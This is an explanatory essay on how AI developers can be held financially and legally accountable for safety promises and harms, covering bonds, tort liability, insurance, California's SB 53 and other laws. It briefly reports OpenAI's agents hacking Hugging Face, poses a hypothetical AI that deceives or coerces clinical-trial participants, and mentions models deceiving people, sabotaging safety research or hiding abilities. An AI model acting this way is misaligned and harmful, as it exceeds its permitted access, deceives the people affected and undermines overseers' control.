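The testing bond works because people can check dates and fingerprints. But completing a test doesn't oblige a developer to act on the result. The developer could promise to forfeit the money if it released a model that failed, but a panel might struggle, as Anthropic did, to tell whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. It may be better to require bonds only for steps that are easy to check, and let a body such as OpenAI's safety committee judge the results.

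Harm bonds have a similar problem. The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from AI, has drafted a model law that counts an event as catastrophic if it kills at least 100 people or does at least $1 billion of property damage. Those thresholds would make a fairly clear trigger, but people would still dispute whether the AI had caused the harm or whether the attacker could have done it without the AI.

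A harm bond also can't deter a disaster that leaves nobody to collect. Even a disaster far short of extinction could cause more damage than a bond could cover. Lawfare cites an estimate that Covid cost the United States $16 trillion, of which Reti's $500 million would have covered about 0.003%. No developer could deposit enough to cover the worst-case damage, as Costanza and Perrings wanted. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government collect money before a disaster, by charging developers compulsory fees based on surveys of experts about the risks they are taking. The fees would be only as accurate as the experts' estimates. A procedure bond can also penalize a developer before a disaster, since the developer forfeits it for skipping the test, whether or not a disaster follows.

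A rich developer might be willing to forfeit a $3 billion bond for a month's lead. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the bond would be 0.2% of the company. If the month was worth $5 billion, the developer would break its promise even knowing it would forfeit the bond. The bond would therefore have to grow automatically with the company's revenue, because a developer is unlikely to volunteer a larger one just as it becomes tempted to break its promise. The terms could also forbid further releases until the developer had replaced a forfeited bond.

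The richest developers would probably ask to guarantee their own bonds, as coal companies did. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that the largest AI companies would self-insure under an insurance mandate if the law let them. A trillion-dollar company could pay $3 billion, but it could also spend years in court before doing so, whereas an escrow agent would already have the money.

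A start-up couldn't post $3 billion. Costanza and Cornwell thought bonds should exclude businesses that can't cover the damage they might do, and suggested that small companies could pool their money. Several coal states have such pools, in which each operator posts a smaller bond and pays into a shared fund. But a company in a pool has less of its own money at stake, so it has less reason to behave well.

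A procedure bond can burden small companies less because its size depends on what the developer would gain by cheating. If a month's head start is worth $5 million to a start-up, a $15 million bond deters it as much as a $3 billion bond deters the larger company, even if their models are equally dangerous. That is still a lot of money for a start-up, but investors who can pay to train an advanced model can probably afford it.

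### Has any developer posted one?

No AI developer appears to have posted a forfeitable bond to back a safety promise, sold an AI catastrophe bond or signed the Windfall Clause. Hua and colleagues' system has handled 16 claims on a live blockchain, all filed as tests. OpenAI's former profit cap is the closest any leading developer has come to the Windfall Clause.

The costs explain much of this. Coal companies post bonds because they can't legally mine without one. An AI developer that voluntarily posted the testing bond would pay about $180 million a year for it, while its rivals could publish the same promise for free.

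## Have developers accepted liability for the harm their models cause?

A developer that has posted no bond can still lose money after an accident, because the people it harmed can sue under ordinary law, whether or not it agreed to be liable. A developer can add to this liability by promising in a contract to pay for certain harms. It can also try to reduce it by limiting damages in its terms of service or asking legislators for protection. Leading developers have both added to their liability and tried to reduce it. So far, they have mostly accepted the cost of copyright claims against their business customers.

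### Negligence and strict liability

Most American injury suits allege negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. Judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a new model has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage, and $40 million of extra testing would remove that risk. The expected damage is $100 million, so a developer that skipped the testing would be negligent. But victims would have to prove that the developer should have done the testing and that it would have prevented the disaster, and the developer would hold most of the evidence.

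Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness. If rubble from a dynamite blast hits you, or your neighbour's pet tiger bites off your hand, the person responsible must compensate you even if they took reasonable precautions. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, uses these examples in *Your AI Breaks It?*, an essay for Noema magazine, and thinks the law should treat the development of the most advanced AI in much the same way. American courts also hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, though the victim has to show a defect.

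A published safety practice can affect a negligence case even if nobody staked anything on it. As Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, courts often judge a company's care by what similar companies do. If five developers test their models for biological weapons risk before release, a sixth that doesn't will look careless.

Common practice doesn't settle what counts as reasonable care, though. In a 1932 case, a tugboat company had to pay for barges lost in a storm because its tugs lacked working radios and so missed a weather warning. Few tugs had radios at the time, but the judge, Learned Hand, thought that a whole industry could lag behind what was reasonable. Courts also tend to treat a company's own rules as evidence of reasonable care, not as the legal standard, partly to avoid punishing companies for setting stricter rules than the law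 requires.

This gives even an abandoned promise some legal weight. If an Anthropic model caused a disaster, the victims' lawyers could show a jury the company's 2023 promise to pause as evidence that it knew of the precaution. But if every developer dropped such promises, lawyers would find it harder to argue that pausing was normal practice.

### The suits over chatbots and deaths

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). The parents allege that ChatGPT isolated their son from the people he loved. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* relies on both strict product liability and negligence, so the family could still win if a court rejected one of those claims.

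A San Francisco judge, Ethan Schulman, is now handling 33 such suits together, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, not a product, which would free it from strict product liability. The families argue that specific design choices, such as making the chatbot emotionally intimate, are defects.

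Courts haven't settled the question. They have usually treated software as a service, as *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) points out. But in an earlier case against the chatbot company Character.AI, a judge treated the chatbot as a product because the family's claims concerned particular design features, according to the National Law Review. That case settled in January 2026 before reaching a jury. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* described the families in the San Francisco cases as still learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible.

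Some suits involve violence against other people. A federal judge refused in April 2026 to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and then himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that, in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A developer whose model had helped a terrorist would probably make a similar argument, so this case may matter beyond chatbots.

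Eight state attorneys general also filed separate but coordinated suits against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, as *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes. The states mainly accuse the company of calling its products safe when they weren't. Their evidence includes OpenAI's unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research. OpenAI had staked nothing on that pledge in 2023, but it now has to defend it in court.

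### What developers have agreed to pay for

In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend business customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its AI assistants, and to pay any settlement or judgment, provided the customer had left the built-in filters on. OpenAI announced a similar "Copyright Shield" that November for ChatGPT Enterprise and for developers who build on its models. Anthropic's commercial terms have included a similar promise since January 2024.

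These promises, called indemnities, have conditions. OpenAI won't pay if the customer switched off safety features, altered the output in a way that caused the infringement, or knew or should have known that the output infringed someone's rights. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from the customer's inputs or modifications. The companies generally don't cover people using free accounts.

The amounts can be large. Anthropic disclosed in its prospectus that some of its indemnities have no cap (Sellers, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). In 2025 it agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about 0.8% of its valuation at the time, for downloading pirated books. Its insurance didn't cover the whole sum.

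Developers had a commercial reason to accept this risk, because companies were reluctant to buy tools that might get them sued. Developers are also better placed than their customers to know what went into a model. Victims of a cyberattack or a pandemic aren't customers, so they can't use their buying power to demand protection. No leading AI developer is known to have promised to compensate them.

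### What the terms of service limit

For most other losses, developers' contracts limit what a customer can recover. OpenAI's December 2024 consumer terms limited its total liability to $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. Anthropic's 2025 consumer terms used the same formula but counted only six months of payments. Someone paying $20 a month could recover at most $240 from OpenAI or $120 from Anthropic. Business contracts commonly cap liability at a year's fees, with exceptions for things like indemnities.

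These caps mostly stop customers from recovering ordinary business losses, such as the cost of an AI agent deleting a database. They don't bind people who never agreed to them, and in many places a child can cancel a contract. California courts also won't enforce terms that excuse a company from its own fraud, deliberate injury or violations of law.

### The carmakers' promise

Some carmakers have gone further. Mercedes-Benz said it would take responsibility for crashes caused by its Drive Pilot system while the system was driving as intended. In the United States, this covered driving on approved motorways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 miles per hour, in heavy traffic, by day and in good weather. The driver had to be ready to take over within ten seconds of a request and remained responsible for ignoring one.

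Within those limits, the promise is a good signal of reliability, since a carmaker with an unreliable system would pay much more to keep it. The limits also keep the promise cheap, because crashes at 40 miles per hour in a traffic jam are rarely fatal. In 2015, Volvo's chief executive made the broader promise to accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself, but a decade later the company still hadn't sold such a car to ordinary drivers.

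An AI developer could copy Mercedes by accepting responsibility for whatever its agent did while the customer used only approved tools and left the standard safeguards on. But an agent's operating conditions are harder to define than a motorway in daylight, because an agent with an internet connection can end up almost anywhere, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face.

### What developers have asked legislators for

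At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting people sue AI companies. Sam Altman asked whether people couldn't already do that. Since then, developers have taken clearer positions on when such suits should succeed.

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophes and let the state's attorney general sue them. In July 2024, Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if legislators amended it to reduce enforcement before any harm and put more emphasis on holding companies responsible for actual catastrophes. It also proposed that the quality of a company's safety plan should count in judging whether the company had taken reasonable care. After amendments, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the governor that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". OpenAI opposed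 the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that the federal government should regulate such risks. Google and Meta also opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

In comments to the White House in March 2025, Google argued that liability should fall on whoever controls each step in making and using an AI system, and that a developer often can't see what its customers do. The argument is reasonable when a bank uses a general model to reject loan applicants, but less convincing when a model can help design a weapon, since only the developer can retrain it.

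OpenAI went further in April 2026 by backing SB 3444, an Illinois bill. According to Fortune (2026), the bill would shield developers of advanced models from liability for causing 100 or more deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage. It would also cover cases where AI enabled someone to make a biological or nuclear weapon. Tolomia (2026), in *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, adds that a developer would qualify only if it had published safety and transparency reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly.

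OpenAI argued that the bill would reduce serious risks while letting people use the technology. But under the bill, a developer whose negligence caused 100 deaths could owe the families nothing, even though one whose negligence caused 99 could owe them a great deal. Anthropic opposed the bill, calling it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

Anthropic's position looks fairly consistent, since in 2024 it asked for liability instead of advance enforcement. The position may also have been easier to take because Anthropic expected to be more careful than its rivals. Neither company has proposed strict liability for itself. In 2025, members of Congress introduced one bill to make AI systems subject to product liability and another to shield developers from liability if they publish certain information, but neither became law.

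### Harms too large to sue over

Even without a shield, liability deters the worst disasters poorly, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. In the earlier example, a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of damage:

| Developer's worth | Most it can lose | Expected loss from the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to pay for everything | $10 trillion | $100 million |
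| $1.5 trillion | $1.5 trillion | $15 million |
| $10 billion | $10 billion | $100,000 |

The extra testing costs $40 million. A developer that could pay for all the harm its model might cause would buy it, but neither the larger company nor the smaller one would. The smaller company is much less able to pay damages, although its model is just as dangerous. Limited liability also protects whatever shareholders own outside the company.

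These figures are optimistic because they apply only if victims can sue and collect damages. A disaster on that scale might leave no functioning courts, and after human extinction nobody would be left to sue. Victims of a pandemic might never learn that AI had helped to start it.

### Damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for part of a possible catastrophe before it happens. When a smaller accident showed that a developer had risked something far worse, courts would award punitive damages on top of compensation for the victim's own losses.

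In one example Gabriel Weil has used, including in the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), an AI system runs a clinical trial and deceives or coerces people into taking part. They suffer injuries that money can compensate. But the accident also shows that the system will deceive people to reach its goal, and a more capable version might have done much more damage.

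The sum can be worked out for the $1.5 trillion developer above. Its release creates $100 million of expected damage from the disaster, but it expects to lose only $15 million, so $85 million is missing. Suppose the same release also has a 1 in 100 chance of a near miss that injures people and does $50 million of damage. A court would need to add

$85 million ÷ 0.01 = $8.5 billion

to the damages for the near miss. The developer would then expect to pay $85 million in punitive damages, $15 million for the disaster and $500,000 in ordinary damages. If the extra testing prevented both the disaster and the near miss, it would save the developer $100.5 million in expected payments, well over its $40 million cost. Without punitive damages it would save only $15.5 million.

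The same calculation for the $10 billion developer gives almost $10 billion, which would take everything it had. Weil therefore also wants compulsory insurance. In a February 2026 talk advertised by Harvard College (2026), he proposed that the required cover grow with a model's dangerous capabilities. Before the release, an insurer that might have to pay $10 billion would charge a careless developer more or refuse to cover it.

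Weil's *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* identifies two gaps in current American law: plaintiffs must prove negligence, and punitive damages are tightly limited. He would close the first with strict liability.

### Objections to Weil's plan

The most obvious problem is that nobody knows whether the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million. In the example, the punitive damages would be $85 billion in the first case and $850 million in the second. Weil could reply that a rough charge is better than the present one, which is close to zero. But a jury would find it hard to choose between those figures, and a developer would appeal against either of them for years.

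A developer might also prevent the near misses without preventing the disaster. If it spent $1 million on a filter that stopped only the smaller accident, it would avoid the $8.5 billion award and leave the larger risk unchanged. In the comments on his LessWrong post, Weil accepted that liability could give companies a strong incentive to eliminate such warning shots. He would therefore base the damages heavily on how closely the two risks are correlated, so that an accident would lead to large punitive damages only if preventing that sort of accident would also make the catastrophe less likely. That is sensible, but the court would have to estimate the correlation as well, and a developer could still hide a near miss.

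Weil's proposal also faces legal obstacles. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional, and the award in the example is 170 times the compensation. California doesn't allow insurance to pay punitive damages, so the state legislature would have to change the law before compulsory insurance could cover them, as Weil wants.

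Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see liability as a useful gap-filler until governments regulate AI properly. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, counters that liability directly addresses the central problem, that developers impose risks on other people. His argument is strongest where regulators don't know what precautions to require, because a developer facing the full cost of the harm would have to find out for itself. Liability offers much less protection if the first serious accident is itself the catastrophe. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is probably the best candidate so far for the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but the ordinary damages for it are likely to be tiny for OpenAI.

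### How nuclear power shares the cost

The United States faced a version of this problem in the 1950s, when private insurers wouldn't cover the worst nuclear accidents and companies wouldn't build reactors without insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant's owner must now buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all large reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, or about $16 billion across roughly 95 reactors. The companies owe nothing beyond that, and Congress decides what else to do for the victims.

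The American fund would not cover a very bad accident. In 2016 Japan's government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at roughly $190 billion, about 12 times the size of the fund. Unlimited liability doesn't help beyond what the company can pay. Japanese law put no limit on the liability of the plant's owner, Tepco, but Tepco couldn't pay and needed a government rescue.

The shared fund gives each company a reason to worry about the others' safety. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, the nuclear industry set up its own inspectorate, which sends experts from one company to examine another's plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about it *Hostages of Each Other*. The fund was probably a smaller motive for these inspections than the fear that another accident would close every plant.

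If five AI developers each owed $20 billion after a disaster caused by any of them, the fund would hold $100 billion and each developer would have a reason to inspect the others, though they might also collude to hide problems. Nuclear companies got a cap on their liability in return for buying insurance, contributing to a common fund, and accepting a regulator that can refuse them a licence. SB 3444 would have given AI developers liability protection mainly in return for publishing documents.

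### What insurers will cover

Insurers are moving away from the AI coverage that Weil's plan would need. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard clauses that American insurers can add to a business's liability policy. The broadest excludes injuries, property damage, and harms such as defamation that arise from generative AI. Another excludes only defamation and similar harms, and the third excludes injuries and property damage caused by a company's products or finished work. A lawyer told Jergler that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use the clauses, but that nobody would know how common the clauses were until customers renewed their policies.

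By November 2026, AI exclusions were spreading through both general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that many other policies don't mention AI, which could leave customers and insurers to argue over coverage after a claim. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could cause "real confusion and uncertainty", according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). For example, if a company's accountant used a chatbot to draft one paragraph of bad advice, it isn't obvious whether the loss arose from AI.

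Some insurers sell cover for AI, including Munich Re, which since 2018 has offered policies that pay if an AI tool performs worse than its maker promised. Insurers also have a little more evidence for setting prices. Sellers (2026), in *Deepfakes and copyright suits are writing AI's first loss history*, reports on a study of 713 incidents and 249 lawsuits. Such records help insurers price common losses, but they contain almost nothing about the rare disasters that matter most here.

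The developers themselves are short of insurance. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources thought the figure was much lower. It also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims. A year later Anthropic told investors that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

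A developer without insurance has more of its own money at stake, so it may be more careful about accidents whose damage it could pay for. But it has no insurer to inspect its work or raise its premium, and victims of a larger accident may get nothing.

### A suit to stop development

If no payment could make up for a catastrophe, the alternative is to ask a court to prevent it. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson 2026).

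The suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets courts ban unlawful or unfair business practices. The nonprofits name five practices, including developing self-improving AI and artificial general intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026). At the time of the report, no court had ruled on the claims and none of the companies had filed a response.

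Much of the evidence comes from the companies' own leaders. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes Amodei's estimate of a roughly 25% chance that AI goes "really, really badly" and Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors about insurance.

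The nonprofits have a difficult case. Private plaintiffs must have lost money or property to sue under this law, although California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can qualify by diverting resources to fight the practice it is challenging. A judge may also think that legislators should decide whether to halt a whole industry.

The executives' warnings could hurt a developer more in an ordinary injury suit. A developer that has publicly described a danger can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen it, and ignoring a known danger can count as recklessness rather than carelessness, which can lead to punitive damages. Company lawyers therefore have a reason to discourage executives from speaking frankly about risk. At a listed company, there is a limit to how much they can keep quiet, because investors can sue if the company hides a serious danger from them.

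## Can the law penalise a developer for breaking its own published safety rules?

People can sue over an injury caused by an AI model only after someone has been hurt. A legislature can act earlier by making developers publish their safety rules and fining those that break them, even if nobody gets hurt. California has had such a law since January 2026. The fine resembles the forfeit on a procedure bond, except that the developer deposits nothing and the state has to sue for the money.

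Older laws can also penalise a company for breaking its voluntary safety rules. If it tells customers or investors that it follows those rules, and doesn't, it may have deceived them.

### California's SB 53

California's *SB 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

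Such a developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks. The statute defines these as foreseeable risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model that helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

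The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside assessors and the security of model weights. The developer sets the thresholds and decides how strong to make the safeguards. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures.

California law requires developers to follow their published frameworks, so a developer whose framework promises an outside test before every release breaks the law if it skips one. The statute separately bans materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception doesn't cover failures to follow the framework, so a developer that misses a promised test by honest mistake has still violated the statute, although a court could impose a smaller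 fine.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year, and may change it at any time without anyone's consent. After a material change, the developer has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. The statute doesn't clearly require notice before the change takes effect, so a developer might drop a test on 1 March, release a model on 2 March and publish the new version and justification on 31 March. A court could decide that the published version binds the developer until it publishes a new one, but no court has ruled on this.

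Only California's attorney general can sue for the fine, which is at most $1 million per violation. A California Legislature analysis lists the changes that weakened the bill before it passed, including a cut in the maximum fine from $10 million.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees may be the first to know about a skipped test. SB 53 bars developers from punishing "covered" employees who report a violation, or a serious danger from a catastrophic risk, to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. It also bars contracts that prevent such reports. A developer would probably break the law if it used exit agreements like OpenAI's old ones, which threatened departing critics with the loss of their equity, to stop a covered employee from reporting.

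The law firm Steptoe points out that an employee who suffers retaliation can sue without waiting for the attorney general to act. Once the employee shows that their report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also have an anonymous internal reporting channel, with monthly updates for the person who reported and quarterly summaries for directors.

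However, SB 53's own whistleblower protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happened to see a falsified test result might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported criticism that late amendments had narrowed eligibility. Legislators also removed contractors. The title is a little harsh, because SB 53 preserves an older state law that protects other employees who report legal violations. Breaking a framework is now such a violation, so SB 53 indirectly protects those employees if they report it to the government.

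### New York and the European Union

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to narrow it. She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). From 1 January 2027, large developers must publish their frameworks and follow them, according to the law firm Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that the amendments cut the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

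The final act does not require outside audits and has no whistleblower protection of its own, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. But it gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, and the department might use that power to demand more specific promises. Illinois has also passed a law on safety frameworks, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* compares it with the other two.

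The European Union's AI Act requires companies to assess and reduce the "systemic risks" of their most capable general-purpose models. Companies can show compliance by following the voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which independent experts drafted for the European Commission. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it meets the act's requirements.

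Signatories of the safety chapter decide in advance what level of risk they will accept, and promise to proceed with a model only if its risks are within that level. They must send the Commission's AI Office their framework and any update within five business days. If a company weakened its framework so much that it no longer dealt with systemic risk, the Commission could treat this as a breach of the act, but California has no equivalent power.

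The last row of this table applies the largest fines to a developer with revenue of $6 billion a quarter. OpenAI's revenue was at about that level in March 2026, when it reported $2 billion a month.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines possible from | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2026 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
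| Who seeks or imposes the fine | Attorney general, through a court | Attorney general | European Commission |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of yearly worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Share of one quarter's revenue | 0.017% | 0.017%, then 0.05% | 12% ($720 million) |

The developer would earn back California's maximum fine for one violation in about 22 minutes. The state would have to prove 2,000 violations, and win the maximum for each, to cancel out the $2 billion gained from an early release. The statute doesn't define what counts as one violation. If a court counted one for every day that an untested model stayed on the market, a full year would cost the developer only $365 million.

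The European fine would be much harder to ignore, though still less than $2 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could cost the developer far more than the fine.

A finding that a developer broke the law could also give accident victims evidence of carelessness, and it might drive customers away. The resulting losses would probably matter more to a large developer than $1 million.

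### Deceiving customers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that mislead consumers about something likely to affect their choices. It used this power against Facebook, which had told users they could keep information private and then shared it more widely. Facebook's 2012 settlement included no fine but ordered the company not to misrepresent its privacy practices. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating that order.

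A similar case against an AI developer might also take years. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind, so a developer might pay nothing until it had misled consumers, accepted an order and then violated that order. The promise must also matter to consumers. Parents may choose a chatbot because its maker says it is safe for teenagers, but few people choose one because of its maker's threshold for biological weapons.

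State attorneys general can sue under their states' consumer laws. The suits against OpenAI show that they can rely on a broken promise as evidence even if no statute required the company to make the promise.

### Misleading investors

A safety claim can also break securities law if it is false and a reasonable investor would consider it important. After the first of two fatal 737 MAX crashes, Boeing assured the public that the aircraft was safe, although it had identified a safety problem internally. The Securities and Exchange Commission accused Boeing of misleading investors, and in 2022 the company agreed to pay $200 million without admitting wrongdoing.

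Investors can also sue, and the sums can be much larger. People who buy shares in a public offering don't have to prove that the company meant to mislead them in its prospectus. If they bought $50 billion of shares and the price fell 10% below the offering price when a false safety claim came to light, they could seek up to $5 billion, or 5,000 times California's largest fine. Anthropic has faced this risk since its listing in November 2026. OpenAI is still private, but people who buy its shares can also sue for fraud.

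A company can reduce the legal risk by wording its commitments more loosely. "We test every model before release" becomes false after one untested release, while "We intend to test our models, but may change our practices at any time" is very hard to prove false. Anthropic used the looser kind of wording when it called its 2026 safety plans "public goals" rather than "hard commitments". It also said in its prospectus that it wanted to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change", though that passage was about the special share held by its trust.

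Courts have often been lenient about general statements of principle. Hewlett-Packard's shareholders sued after its chief executive broke the ethics code the company had promoted. In 2017 a federal appeals court in California ruled against them, reasoning that such a code states a company's aspirations and doesn't guarantee that everyone obeys it.

Warning investors that a problem could occur doesn't excuse a company for hiding that it already has. Alphabet told investors that security flaws could harm its business when, according to a shareholder suit, it already knew about a flaw in its Google+ social network. The same appeals court let much of the suit proceed, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million. A developer that has skipped a promised test would therefore take a risk by telling investors only that it "may" fail to follow its framework.

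Congress gave listed companies extra protection for forecasts accompanied by suitable warnings, but not for forecasts made in an initial public offering. Anthropic will therefore have more protection for plans described in its annual reports than it had for those in its prospectus, though a court would consider the warnings in either document. When a company reserves more discretion, investors have less to sue over and outsiders learn less from its promise.

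### Enforcement so far

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, though the company lacked definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that the framework then required safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI hadn't put them in place. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods. OpenAI believed this model couldn't, based on proxy tests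 and its staff's judgement, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him. A judge might agree, but the dispute shows that even a case about a fairly specific promise would be hard to win. OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and chose the tests. It could also have avoided the argument by amending the framework before the release and publishing a justification. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it couldn't confirm or deny an investigation.

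A second accusation followed OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Calvin told Fortune (2026) that the unreleased model involved appeared to have met the framework's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which requires safeguards before development can continue. If he is right, OpenAI may have broken a promise about development even though it had not released the model.

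California said the attack didn't meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). The law counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, or if the wider damage reaches the catastrophic level. A model deceiving its developer can also count, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The reporting decision doesn't settle whether OpenAI broke its separate duty to follow its framework.

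State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Pho that passing a narrower bill than his original one had been a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had lobbied against the previous year. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suspected that tougher rules might also help OpenAI hold back competitors. Both motives are possible. The request would be more plausible as a costly signal if OpenAI had asked for a larger fine for breaking its own framework.

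Officials have mostly responded with broader powers. In August, Pennsylvania's attorney general joined a 15-state coalition that demanded answers from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed the company and then sued it. His office was also monitoring the industry's compliance with state law, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He had started building a team for this work by February, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*.

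The FTC confirmed in September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies (Associated Press, *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers*, 2026). It then subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). A source told Axios that each subpoena ran to more than 50 pages and covered marketing materials as well as safeguards (Bot Mutiny, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports*, 2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC may compare what the companies did with what they told customers. On 26 October, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives (Curi, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

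No court is known to have fined a developer under SB 53.

### Rewriting the rules instead of breaking them

SB 53 penalises a developer for breaking its published safety framework but not for weakening it. A company that promises a month of outside testing and stops after three weeks has violated the law, while one that promises only "appropriate" testing and does a week probably hasn't. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the first company to adopt the vaguer wording.

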